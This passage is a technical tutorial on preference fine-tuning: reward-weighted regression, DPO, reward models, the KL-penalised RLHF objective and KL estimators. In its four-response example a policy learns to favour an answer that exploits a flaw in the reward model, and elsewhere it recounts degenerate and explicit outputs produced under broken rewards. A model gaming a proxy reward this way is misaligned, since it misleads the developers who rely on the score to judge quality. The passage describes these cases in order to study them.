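$$-\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)\,\ln\pi(y\mid x)=Z(x)\,\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\Vert\,\pi)+\text{entropy of }\tilde\pi\Big],\qquad \tilde\pi=\frac{\mu\,w}{Z(x)}$$

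where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\mu w$ over all responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, use this identity to show that weighted training on a fixed dataset still minimises a forward KL. The weights change only the target, from $\mu$ to $\tilde\pi$. Here is the target for three responses with rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

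| Response | Reward | Starting probability | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Q | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| R | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The exponential weight is justified because, if the samples come from the reference policy, it makes $\tilde\pi$ the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL, as derived in the next section. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, supervised training would therefore reach the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

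Exponential weighting makes poor use of a finite dataset. At $\beta=0.1$, a response with a reward one point higher than another's gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight, so a few examples can dominate a batch.

The factor $Z(x)$ can also weight prompts arbitrarily, because comparisons determine a prompt's scores only up to an additive constant. Adding $c$ to all of a prompt's scores does not change its target, but it multiplies the prompt's weight in the loss by $e^{c/\beta}$, so the constant alone can make a prompt dominate training. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt removes the constant.

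### Adding a quality label

Developers can also keep the rejected responses. They record the preference in the prompt by adding a label such as "good" or "bad" before each response, train on all the responses, and supply the "good" label when the model is in use.

If the labels record which response won each comparison, this method has the same target as the filter. In the example where 80% of readers prefer P, a policy that fits the data exactly produces P with probability 0.744 after "good" and 0.456 after "bad". Comparing the two figures reveals the readers' preference, but generating with the "good" label uses only the first.

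The evidence matches this. Tajwar and colleagues, reviewing earlier results, note that training on quality labels did not beat ordinary SFT in AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from preferences. Quark, which attaches quality labels to fresh samples from the current policy, beat SFT but did worse than reinforcement learning and DPO-like methods trained on fresh samples.

### Pushing rejected responses down

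All of these methods only ever raise the probability of responses, so a poor answer loses probability only because others gain it. *Unlikelihood training* lowers the rejected response directly. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)+c\,\ln\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

with a positive constant $c$. Both halves of the comparison now affect the policy. What the loss lacks is a stopping point. Its first term cannot fall below zero, whereas the second can fall for ever as the loser's probability approaches zero. With $c=1$, cutting the loser from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by 2.3, exactly as much as raising the winner from 0.1 to 1. The gradient shows the same imbalance. The push on the winner's logit is $1-\pi(y_w)$, which fades as the winner becomes likely. The push on the loser's logit is $-c\,(1-\pi(y_l))$, which is strongest when the loser has almost vanished.

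Rafailov and colleagues tested unlikelihood training on film-review sentiment, with values of $c$ from 0.05 to 1. They left it out of their summarisation and dialogue tests because its responses were generally meaningless, which they attribute to lowering likelihood without constraint. One of the summaries they print begins with "girl" and then repeats "when" dozens of times. DPO also lowers the likelihood of the losing response, but does so less strongly once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide enough margin.

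Lowering the probability of rejected responses can work if the reduction is limited. In a toy problem, Tajwar and colleagues added an unlikelihood term to best-of-n training but applied it only while a rejected response's probability was above a threshold. This version clearly beat plain best-of-n and matched IPO, a method closely related to DPO.

### When good answers are rare

Tajwar and colleagues built that toy problem to find out when supervised methods are enough. Each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the starting policy gave the highest probability to tokens near number 15. One reward function peaked at token 20, close to those likely tokens, and the other at token 70. Under the starting policy, token 70 is nearly nine times less likely than token 15, so a string of ten 70s is more than a billion times less likely than a string of ten 15s.

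When trained on a fixed dataset, best-of-n and reward-weighted regression performed worse than IPO, though reward-weighted regression came closer when the reward peaked near the responses the policy already tended to produce. In a simpler version of the experiment, with one-token responses and the same reward peak, best-of-n performed best.

The team then repeated the test with language models and rewards based on length. Responses averaged 203 tokens. In one task the shorter response always won, so the ideal length was zero. In another, the response closer to the average length won. SFT on the winners did about as well as DPO when the target was the average length, but far worse when the target was zero.

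Suppose response lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 400 tokens, and the shorter of two responses is always preferred. The average response is 200 tokens long, and the average preferred response is 133. SFT on the preferred responses fits their distribution, so the model's average length settles at about 133, however long training runs. A loss that contrasts the two responses has no such target, and continues to favour shorter responses even below the lengths common in the data.

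The paper reports results at convergence for four methods, including a version of reward-weighted regression that draws fresh samples:

| Method | Toy problem, distant peak (reward) | Shortest response wins (average tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| IPO / DPO, fixed dataset | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| Reward-weighted regression, fresh samples | 0.88 | 65.5 |
| PPO, fresh samples | 0.92 | 20.5 |
| IPO / DPO, fresh samples | 0.92 | 1.0 |

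With fresh samples, a purely supervised loss did better than IPO with a fixed dataset in the toy problem, but not in the length task. The length result for reward-weighted regression varied widely between runs, with a spread of 37 tokens. So the source of the samples can matter as much as the choice between supervised and contrastive losses.

Reusing samples too many times harmed supervised methods. In the length task, two gradient updates per sample improved best-of-n, but many more made it worse, while PPO still worked with eight. PPO does not update on samples that have become too unlike the current policy, whereas a likelihood loss keeps moving the policy back towards the older version that generated them.

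On more realistic preference data, DPO again improved the model more than SFT on the winners did. One test used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, and another used Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several strong models. A separate reward model gave the final scores in both tests. SFT on the winners also raised the probability of the rejected responses, as Hong and colleagues had found, and the difference in log-probability between winning and rejected responses stayed near zero.

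The paper attributes these results to the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised losses minimise forward KL, whereas reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL, which the paper proves can move probability faster. The proof covers responses that already have appreciable probability. For rare responses, forward KL can be faster. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and one has probability 0.01 and a target of 0.9. By the paper's formulas, the gradient raising its logit is 0.89 under forward KL and 0.07 under reverse KL. A supervised loss would raise the rare response quickly if the data contained enough examples of it. Samples from the starting policy contain very few, and this shortage seems the better explanation for slow progress in such cases.

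### Reward-weighted training on fresh samples

If the shortage of samples is the main problem, a weighted supervised loss should do well once it draws its samples from the current policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, tested such a method, which they call DAR. At each step the current policy $\pi_t$ generates several responses to a prompt. Their advantage $A$ is the reward minus the average for that prompt, rescaled across the batch. The policy then trains on all of them with the SFT loss, multiplied by

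$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The exponential rewards good responses. The ratio acts as an anchor by reducing the weight of responses that have become much more common than they were at the start. With $\alpha=0.1$, a response that is now 7.4 times as likely keeps 82% of its weight. A cap, which worked best at 20, prevents a few responses from dominating.

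The team trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks using feedback from a larger Qwen model, then used GPT-4-Turbo to compare the results with the starting model. The strongest reinforcement-learning baseline was GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

| Task | DPO, fixed dataset | DPO, fresh samples | GRPO | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 67.2% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 98.3% |
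| Helpfulness | 81.3% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 93.2% |
| Harmlessness | 77.9% | 83.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% |

On these tests, a supervised loss outperforms reinforcement learning. DAR's average lead over GRPO is 7.3 points, though about 70% of that comes from the summaries and almost none from harmlessness. With Qwen2.5-7B as the model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR averaged 82.6% and the best reinforcement-learning method 76.7%.

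Another experiment compared DAR with plain best-of-n fine-tuning, which was also repeated on fresh samples. Both started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and used a reward model trained on human preferences. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, best-of-n won 49.8% of comparisons with the starting model, no better than chance. GRPO won 50.5% and DAR 54.2%. Fresh samples alone were therefore not enough to improve on the starting model, and keeping only the top response seems to have discarded much of the reward model's information.

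DAR also differs from best-of-n and GRPO in its anchor, so its lead over them does not isolate the effect of reward weighting. When He and colleagues removed the pull towards the starting policy by setting $\alpha$ to zero, responses became needlessly long, and 8% of them lacked the token that marks the end. The method also needs fresh samples throughout training, so a developer who has only a fixed set of comparisons cannot use it.

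### Why a reward model helps if it adds no information

Training a reward model on comparisons and then optimising a policy against it often gives better policies than training the policy directly on the same comparisons. This happens even though fresh samples add no new human judgements, since their scores come from the reward model.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training directly on comparisons with DPO leads to the same policy as learning a reward model and optimising it under a KL penalty. DPO, unlike SFT, uses both the winners and the losers. Suppose 80% of readers prefer P to Q, and the reference policy gives P a probability of 0.6 and Q 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P's reward is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, higher than Q's. With $\beta=1$, optimising that reward under a KL penalty multiplies the reference odds of 1.5 by 4, which gives odds of 6 and a probability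 of 0.857 for P. DPO fits the change in odds from the reference directly to the readers' choices. The best fit is also a factor of 4, so P again gets 0.857. The theorem extends this to whole language models if optimisation is exact and the reward models can represent the same set of reward functions as the policies.

The team compared the two routes by training Pythia models with between 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Policies and reward models started from the same SFT model and used the same 92,900 comparisons. Both routes used the DPO loss with the same settings. The direct route applied the loss to the human comparisons, while the two-stage route generated 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and applied the loss to the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, and the two-stage route won by 10 to 12 percentage points. A further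 round of ranking and training also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human data.

The controls count against several explanations:

- **Better anchoring to the reference.** Both routes used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained.
- **An easier optimisation problem.** If extra samples made the search easier, more of them should have helped further. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
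- **More varied training data for the reward model.** The gain over DPO persisted when all the comparisons came from the SFT model's own outputs.
- **Better generalisation by reward models.** They did rank unfamiliar summaries more accurately, but they were also more accurate on familiar kinds of summary, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

Swamy and colleagues favour the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so that training needs fewer comparisons to find a good reward model than to find a good policy. Optimising against that reward model narrows the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO must search among all policies. In support, a reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

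The idea also implies that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The team tested this with two-word summaries, which need little planning, and the gain from the second stage fell to about one point. When they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a particular human-written summary, the second stage brought no gain. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out.

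Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries are too short for one method to do much better than another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model isn't given the reference summary used to compute the score, so it may have predicted the score poorly.

A further prediction is that the gap will close once there are enough comparisons to teach the policy directly, but it stayed roughly constant as the team varied the amount of data up to the full dataset.

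## The KL-penalised objective and its solution

The exponential weights in reward-weighted regression come from an objective that developers also optimise directly with reinforcement learning. This objective is the policy's average reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference policy, and it has an exact solution.

### The objective

For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, the objective is

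$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Training maximises the average of $J$ over prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same formula.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how many points of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. If $\beta$ is 2, moving the policy one nat further from the reference increases the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than two points.

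Writing out the KL divergence turns the penalty into a deduction from each response's score:

$$R(y)=r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Ziegler and colleagues trained on this modified reward. A response that is 7.4 times as likely as under the reference loses $2\beta$ points, while one that is less likely than under the reference gains some. Because a response's modified reward falls as the policy makes it more likely, putting all the probability on one response is rarely optimal.

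### Deriving the best policy

Start by taking $-\beta$ outside the sum:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\ln e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, but the values in the denominator don't generally sum to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

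$$Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The denominator is now $Z\,\pi^*(y)$. The probabilities in $\pi$ sum to one, so $\ln Z$ comes out of the sum:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ depends on the reference, the rewards and $\beta$, but not on $\pi$, so training can raise $J$ only by lowering $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$. That divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives $J = \beta\ln Z$. Lambert, who derives the same result, calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference".

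The penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, where training starts, while the divergence in the last formula measures how far it still is from $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that the equivalence also holds for any restricted set of policies. So if a neural network cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi^*)$.

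For any two responses, $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Only differences in reward affect $\pi^*$, so the arbitrary zero point of a reward model does no harm. Doubling every reward has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. If two responses have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under $\pi^*$ as under the reference policy.

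### Four responses and a flaw in the reward model

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A, B and C are increasingly good answers, and the reward model scores them correctly. D is a bad answer that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward model, so its proxy reward is 6 while its true reward is −4. The reference almost never produces it. With $\beta=1$, the calculation runs as follows:

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Product | Probability under $\pi^*$ |
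|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.599 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.599 | 0.234 |
| B | 0.300 | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.319 |
| C | 0.100 | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.289 |
| D | 0.001 | 6 | −4 | 403.43 | 0.403 | 0.158 |

Each product is the reference probability times the exponential factor. The products sum to $Z=2.557$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the last column. The average true reward is $0.319+0.578-0.631=0.266$.

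The formula for $J$ implies that, at the optimum, the KL divergence from the reference equals the average proxy reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\ln Z$. Here that is 1.844 minus 0.939, or 0.90 nats.

Repeating the calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives:

| β | Probability of D | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 |
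| 4 | 0.004 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 1.84 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.952 | 5.79 | −3.73 | 6.43 |

Lowering $\beta$ to 2 mostly moves probability from A to B and C, and the true reward rises. The true reward peaks at about 0.70, near $\beta=1.7$. At $\beta=1$ the policy is already worse than the reference it started from, and at 0.5 it gives the bad answer 95% of the time. A developer who could see only the proxy reward could not find the peak, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall.

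The change is abrupt because $\beta$ is in an exponent. Halving it squares every factor, so D's factor goes from 403 at $\beta=1$ to about 163,000 at $\beta=0.5$. A response that is $k$ times rarer than another under the reference becomes the more likely of the two when its reward is higher by more than $\beta\ln k$. D is 599 times rarer than A and scores 6 points more, so it becomes more likely than A when $\beta$ falls below $6/\ln 599 \approx 0.94$.

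At $\beta=1$, always answering D still scores worse than staying at the reference policy. A policy that always answered D would get a reward of 6 and a KL penalty of $\ln 1000$, or 6.91, for a total of −0.91. The reference scores 0.51 on the same objective, and $\pi^*$ scores 0.94.

### Very strong penalties, very weak ones, and responses with no probability

As $\beta$ grows, every exponential factor approaches 1 and $\pi^*$ approaches the reference. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, probability concentrates on the response with the highest proxy reward, which in the example is D. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in the same proportions as under the reference.

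The formula multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, so a response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, whatever its reward. Giving such a response any probability would make the KL penalty infinite. If the reference had given D zero probability, the policy at $\beta=0.5$ would average a true reward of about 1.59 instead of −3.73. The same rule would also exclude an excellent answer that the reference could not produce.

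Language models, however, give every response some positive probability, so the rule never strictly applies to them. If one response is a billion times less likely than another under the base policy, its reward must be $\beta\ln 10^9$, or about $20.7\beta$, points higher for the two to be equally likely under the optimal policy. At $\beta=0.05$, the value in one training library that Lambert cites, the required difference is about one point.

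Such a response usually stays out because training never samples it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes the responses with non-zero probability from those that a realistic number of samples would turn up. Training can move a response from the first group into the second, but it never changes which responses have non-zero probability. *SAGE* (2026) treats this as a drawback of the penalty when training on problems with checkable answers, because the update multiplies reference probabilities and so leaves good solutions that the reference rarely produces underexplored.

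### From melodies to language models

The idea comes from control theory, where *KL control* means maximising a reward while penalising divergence from a default way of acting. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The network's melodies were dull, and 63% of their notes belonged to excessively repeated runs.

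The team wrote rewards based on rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key and resolving leaps. They then trained one copy of the original network on those rewards and kept another frozen as the reference. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing.

A version trained on the rules alone, with no reference, lost what the network had learned from the songs. The original network gave that version's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, equivalent to a probability of 0.026 per note, which is about the same as choosing at random among the 38 possible actions.

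Jaques and colleagues wanted the reference because they knew their rules only partly described good melodies. They had the same difficulty when they turned to designing drug-like molecules. The model produced degenerate strings, such as a long chain of carbon atoms, that earned a high reward, so they had to add further terms to the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty from this work to a pretrained language model and replaced the handwritten rules with a reward learned from human comparisons. Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular way to regularise training on human feedback in 2026.

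### What the penalty is for

People give different reasons for the penalty. A better reward would eliminate some of these reasons, but one would remain.

The best-known reason for the KL penalty, given by Stiennon and colleagues, is that it keeps the policy near the responses that the reward model was trained on. This is how the penalty limits response D in the example. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error of a trained policy and includes a separate term for error in the learned reward, including the extra error that arises when the policy's responses differ from the reward model's training data. A perfect reward would remove this reason for the penalty, and fresh comparisons would partly remove it. During some runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on samples from the current policy, which addresses the same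 problem without holding the policy back.

Another reason for the penalty is to keep the text fluent. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, labellers judged how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was, and the team relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. They also ran a test without the penalty, using a classifier's score for positive sentiment as the reward. The policy ended up giving the same continuation to every prompt they printed. It included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated such continuations 99.97% positive.

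The team also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many responses. The output was slightly more varied gibberish with the same score. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) explains why the bonus was not enough:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\underbrace{-\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi(y)}_{\text{entropy of }\pi}+\underbrace{\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{average log-probability under the reference}}$$

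The KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a term that is high when the reference model assigns the text high probability. With an entropy bonus alone, nothing in the objective would favour natural language over noise.

Text can be fluent without being good, as Ziegler and colleagues found when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the KL penalty still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labellers were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. Training ran overnight, and the team noticed the error only after the run had finished.

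The remaining reason for the penalty is to keep responses varied, which would matter even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that if the objective is only the average reward, any probability on a response below the top score lowers it. The optimal policy therefore puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. If we removed D from the example and the reward model had no flaws, the optimal policy without a penalty would answer C every time.

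Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation or summarisation, where the user wants one good output, because it shows how uncertain the model is. It also allows methods that draw several answers and combine them, such as taking the most common answer to a question.

In experiments, the penalty preserves variety but lowers the reward somewhat. *SuperHF* (2023) compares two training runs on a LLaMA model that differ only in the penalty. Without it, the completions became very similar to one another and received the highest rewards. With a coefficient of 0.35, they stayed almost as varied as the original model's, and the reward was slightly lower. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.075 made the outputs more varied and lowered their reward-model scores.

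*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling during training without the KL penalty. The penalty preserves diversity but lowers accuracy on the training problems. This trade is more worthwhile when the reference policy is already capable, because its variety helps the model on new problems. With a weak reference, the penalty mainly slows learning, because the policy must stay close to a distribution full of wrong answers.

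### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule for revising a probability given evidence. The reference is the prior, the probability of each response before we consider the reward. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for that response, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior.

They make this exact by introducing an event $O$, that a response meets the goal, and setting its probability to

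$$P(O\mid y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them ensures this without changing $\pi^*$. For example, if $r(y)$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, then $P(O\mid y)$ is the probability that the text is inoffensive, and $\pi^*$ is the reference policy's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

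In the four-response example, subtracting 6 from each reward gives −6, −5, −4 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the evidence factors are 0.0025, 0.0067, 0.018 and 1. D's prior is only one in a thousand, but its evidence factor is 403 times A's, so correctly applying Bayes' rule to this false evidence raises D's probability to 0.158.

In this interpretation, $\beta$ sets how much to trust the reward model. A high score is weak evidence when $\beta$ is large and nearly conclusive when it is small. The same $\beta$ applies to every response, so the formula does not discount D's score for coming from a region where the reward model has seen little data, except to the extent that such responses also have a low prior.

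Under this reading, choosing the target distribution is also separate from approximating it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates the target by *variational inference*, which fits a manageable distribution to a posterior by minimising a KL divergence. Another way is to draw many responses from the reference and reweight them by $e^{r/\beta}$. Ziegler and colleagues used reweighting to estimate how well the best possible policy would do on their sentiment reward. Their own policy still fell clearly short of that estimate after 2 million training samples, but longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the estimate at large KL divergences, where the optimal policy favours continuations too rare to sample from the reference.

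The policies in the four-response table match their targets exactly, so the failure at $\beta=0.5$ comes entirely from the target. With a reward model like that one, a better optimiser would make a real policy worse.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that models degenerate when trained to maximise reward without a divergence term, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. They therefore attribute the good results to the divergence.

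This is convincing as a description of the optimum but now looks too strong as a prediction about training, because recipes such as GLM-5's drop the penalty and still train successfully. A policy that starts from the reference and stops long before convergence need not end up near the collapsed optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) makes a similar assumption, that such a policy typically stays close to its starting point in KL divergence. The Bayesian reading also offers little help in choosing $\beta$, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge.

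### Yes-or-no rewards

Many rewards depend only on whether a response passes a check, such as whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Every passing response scores 1 and every failing response scores 0. Dymetman points out that without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that preserves the full range of correct answers.

The penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the reference. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the reference with the failing responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. In one of his examples, five responses have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three pass. The filtered model gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Its KL divergence from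 the reference is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always gave the first response would also pass every time, but its divergence would be 2.30 nats.

Yes-or-no rewards also make the effect of $\beta$ easy to state. If the reference passes with probability $p$, the pass rate under $\pi^*$ is

$$\mu=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{(1-p)+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

so the penalty allows training to multiply the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$. The value of $\beta$ that gives a 90% pass rate depends heavily on where the reference starts:

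| Reference pass rate | β for a 90% pass rate | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 |
| 90% | infinite (no change needed) | 0 |

Dymetman concludes that the target pass rate is a more meaningful setting than $\beta$. Prompts in any real dataset vary in difficulty, so the formula also implies that the same $\beta$ gives them different pass rates. With $\beta=0.455$, a reference pass rate of 50% rises to 90%, but one of 1% rises only to about 8%.

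Part of the penalty therefore falls on the improvement itself. For a yes-or-no reward, the KL divergence from the reference is the sum of two terms. One measures the change in the pass rate, as shown in the table, and the other measures the change in the proportions among the passing responses and among the failing ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues against penalising the whole policy because doing so doesn't distinguish these changes. It proposes a penalty that applies only to the proportions among correct responses, so that the policy can become correct more often without being penalised for it.

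Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested how well the ordinary KL penalty preserves variety in a small problem with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of actions earned the same reward. GRPO kept both groups for any positive $\beta$, as the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts.

Dymetman obtained the opposite result with a policy that could not represent the target. The responses were sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched. Nine of the 27 possible sequences passed. The policy's choice of last token depended only on the middle token, so it could not learn the rule directly, but it could still pass by repeating one token three times. At $\beta=0.2$ it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at $\beta=0.1$ it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would have given about half its probability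 to the other six passing sequences, which the policy rarely produced.

Other policies of the same limited kind came much closer to the filtered model, but they passed less often, and at a small $\beta$ the pass rate dominates the objective. A large neural network is far more flexible than this toy policy, but it may also be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, while it can easily memorise one correct answer. Even when Dymetman made the toy policy flexible enough to represent the target, gradient descent from the reference collapsed at very small values of $\beta$, because the steep early gain from passing more often pushed the policy towards a few sequences.

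## Computing and tuning the penalty during training

Since nobody can list every possible response, training code estimates the KL divergence from responses the policy samples. Several estimates are common, and some keep the policy much closer to the reference than others.

### One training step

Lambert, in *Regularization*, a textbook chapter, gives short code for the calculation. The policy generates a response. The policy and the frozen reference then each process that response once, which yields the probability that each model gives to every token in it. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the token's log-ratio. Here is a response of four tokens:

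| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.12 |

The log-ratios add up to 1.49. If the reward model scores the response at 1.20 and $\beta$ is 0.1, training uses a reward of $1.20-0.149$, or 1.05. PPO can also penalise each token according to its own log-ratio, so that the penalty falls on the first and third tokens, where the drift occurred.

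The token log-ratios of a response add up to $\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, and the KL divergence is the average of this sum over responses sampled from the policy. Since this response comes from the policy, its sum is a one-sample estimate of the KL divergence, and the mean over many such responses approaches the exact value.

The summed log-ratio for a single response can be negative, even though the KL divergence is never below zero. Suppose a policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.5 each. The common response has a log-ratio of 0.59 and the rare one −1.61. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, these average 0.37, which is the true KL, but about one sample in ten gives an estimate of −1.61.

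*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that an estimate averaged over several samples can also be negative, and proposes a *Rao-Blackwellised* estimator, which replaces a random quantity with its average wherever that average is computable. A language model's softmax gives the whole distribution over the next token, so code can compute the exact divergence at each position instead of estimating it from the one sampled token. The preceding tokens are still sampled at random, but no position contributes a negative amount.

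### Three estimators of the same quantity

Most training code uses one of three simpler formulas, which Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out in a blog post. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

$$k_1=-\ln\rho,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2,\qquad k_3=\rho-1-\ln\rho$$

The log-ratio in the worked example is $k_1$. It is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the KL divergence, but it is noisy because positive and negative samples have to cancel. The estimator $k_2$ squares the log-ratio, which removes the negative values but introduces some bias.

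$k_3$ adds $\rho-1$ to $k_1$. Under the policy, the average of $\rho$ is $\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}=1$, so the addition leaves the average unchanged. It reduces the noise when the two policies are close, because $\rho-1$ and $k_1$ have opposite signs. $k_3$ is also never negative, since $\ln\rho$ never exceeds $\rho-1$.

The table gives the average of each estimator and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation of a single sample. The reference gives each response a probability of 0.5.

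| Policy | True KL | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.0050 | 0.0050 ± 0.0998 | 0.0050 ± 0.0005 | 0.0050 ± 0.0007 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.368 | 0.368 ± 0.659 | 0.285 ± 0.337 | 0.368 ± 0.674 |

For the policy close to the reference, $k_3$ is unbiased and has less than a hundredth of the noise of $k_1$. For the more distant policy, $k_3$ is no better than $k_1$, and $k_2$ is 23% too low.

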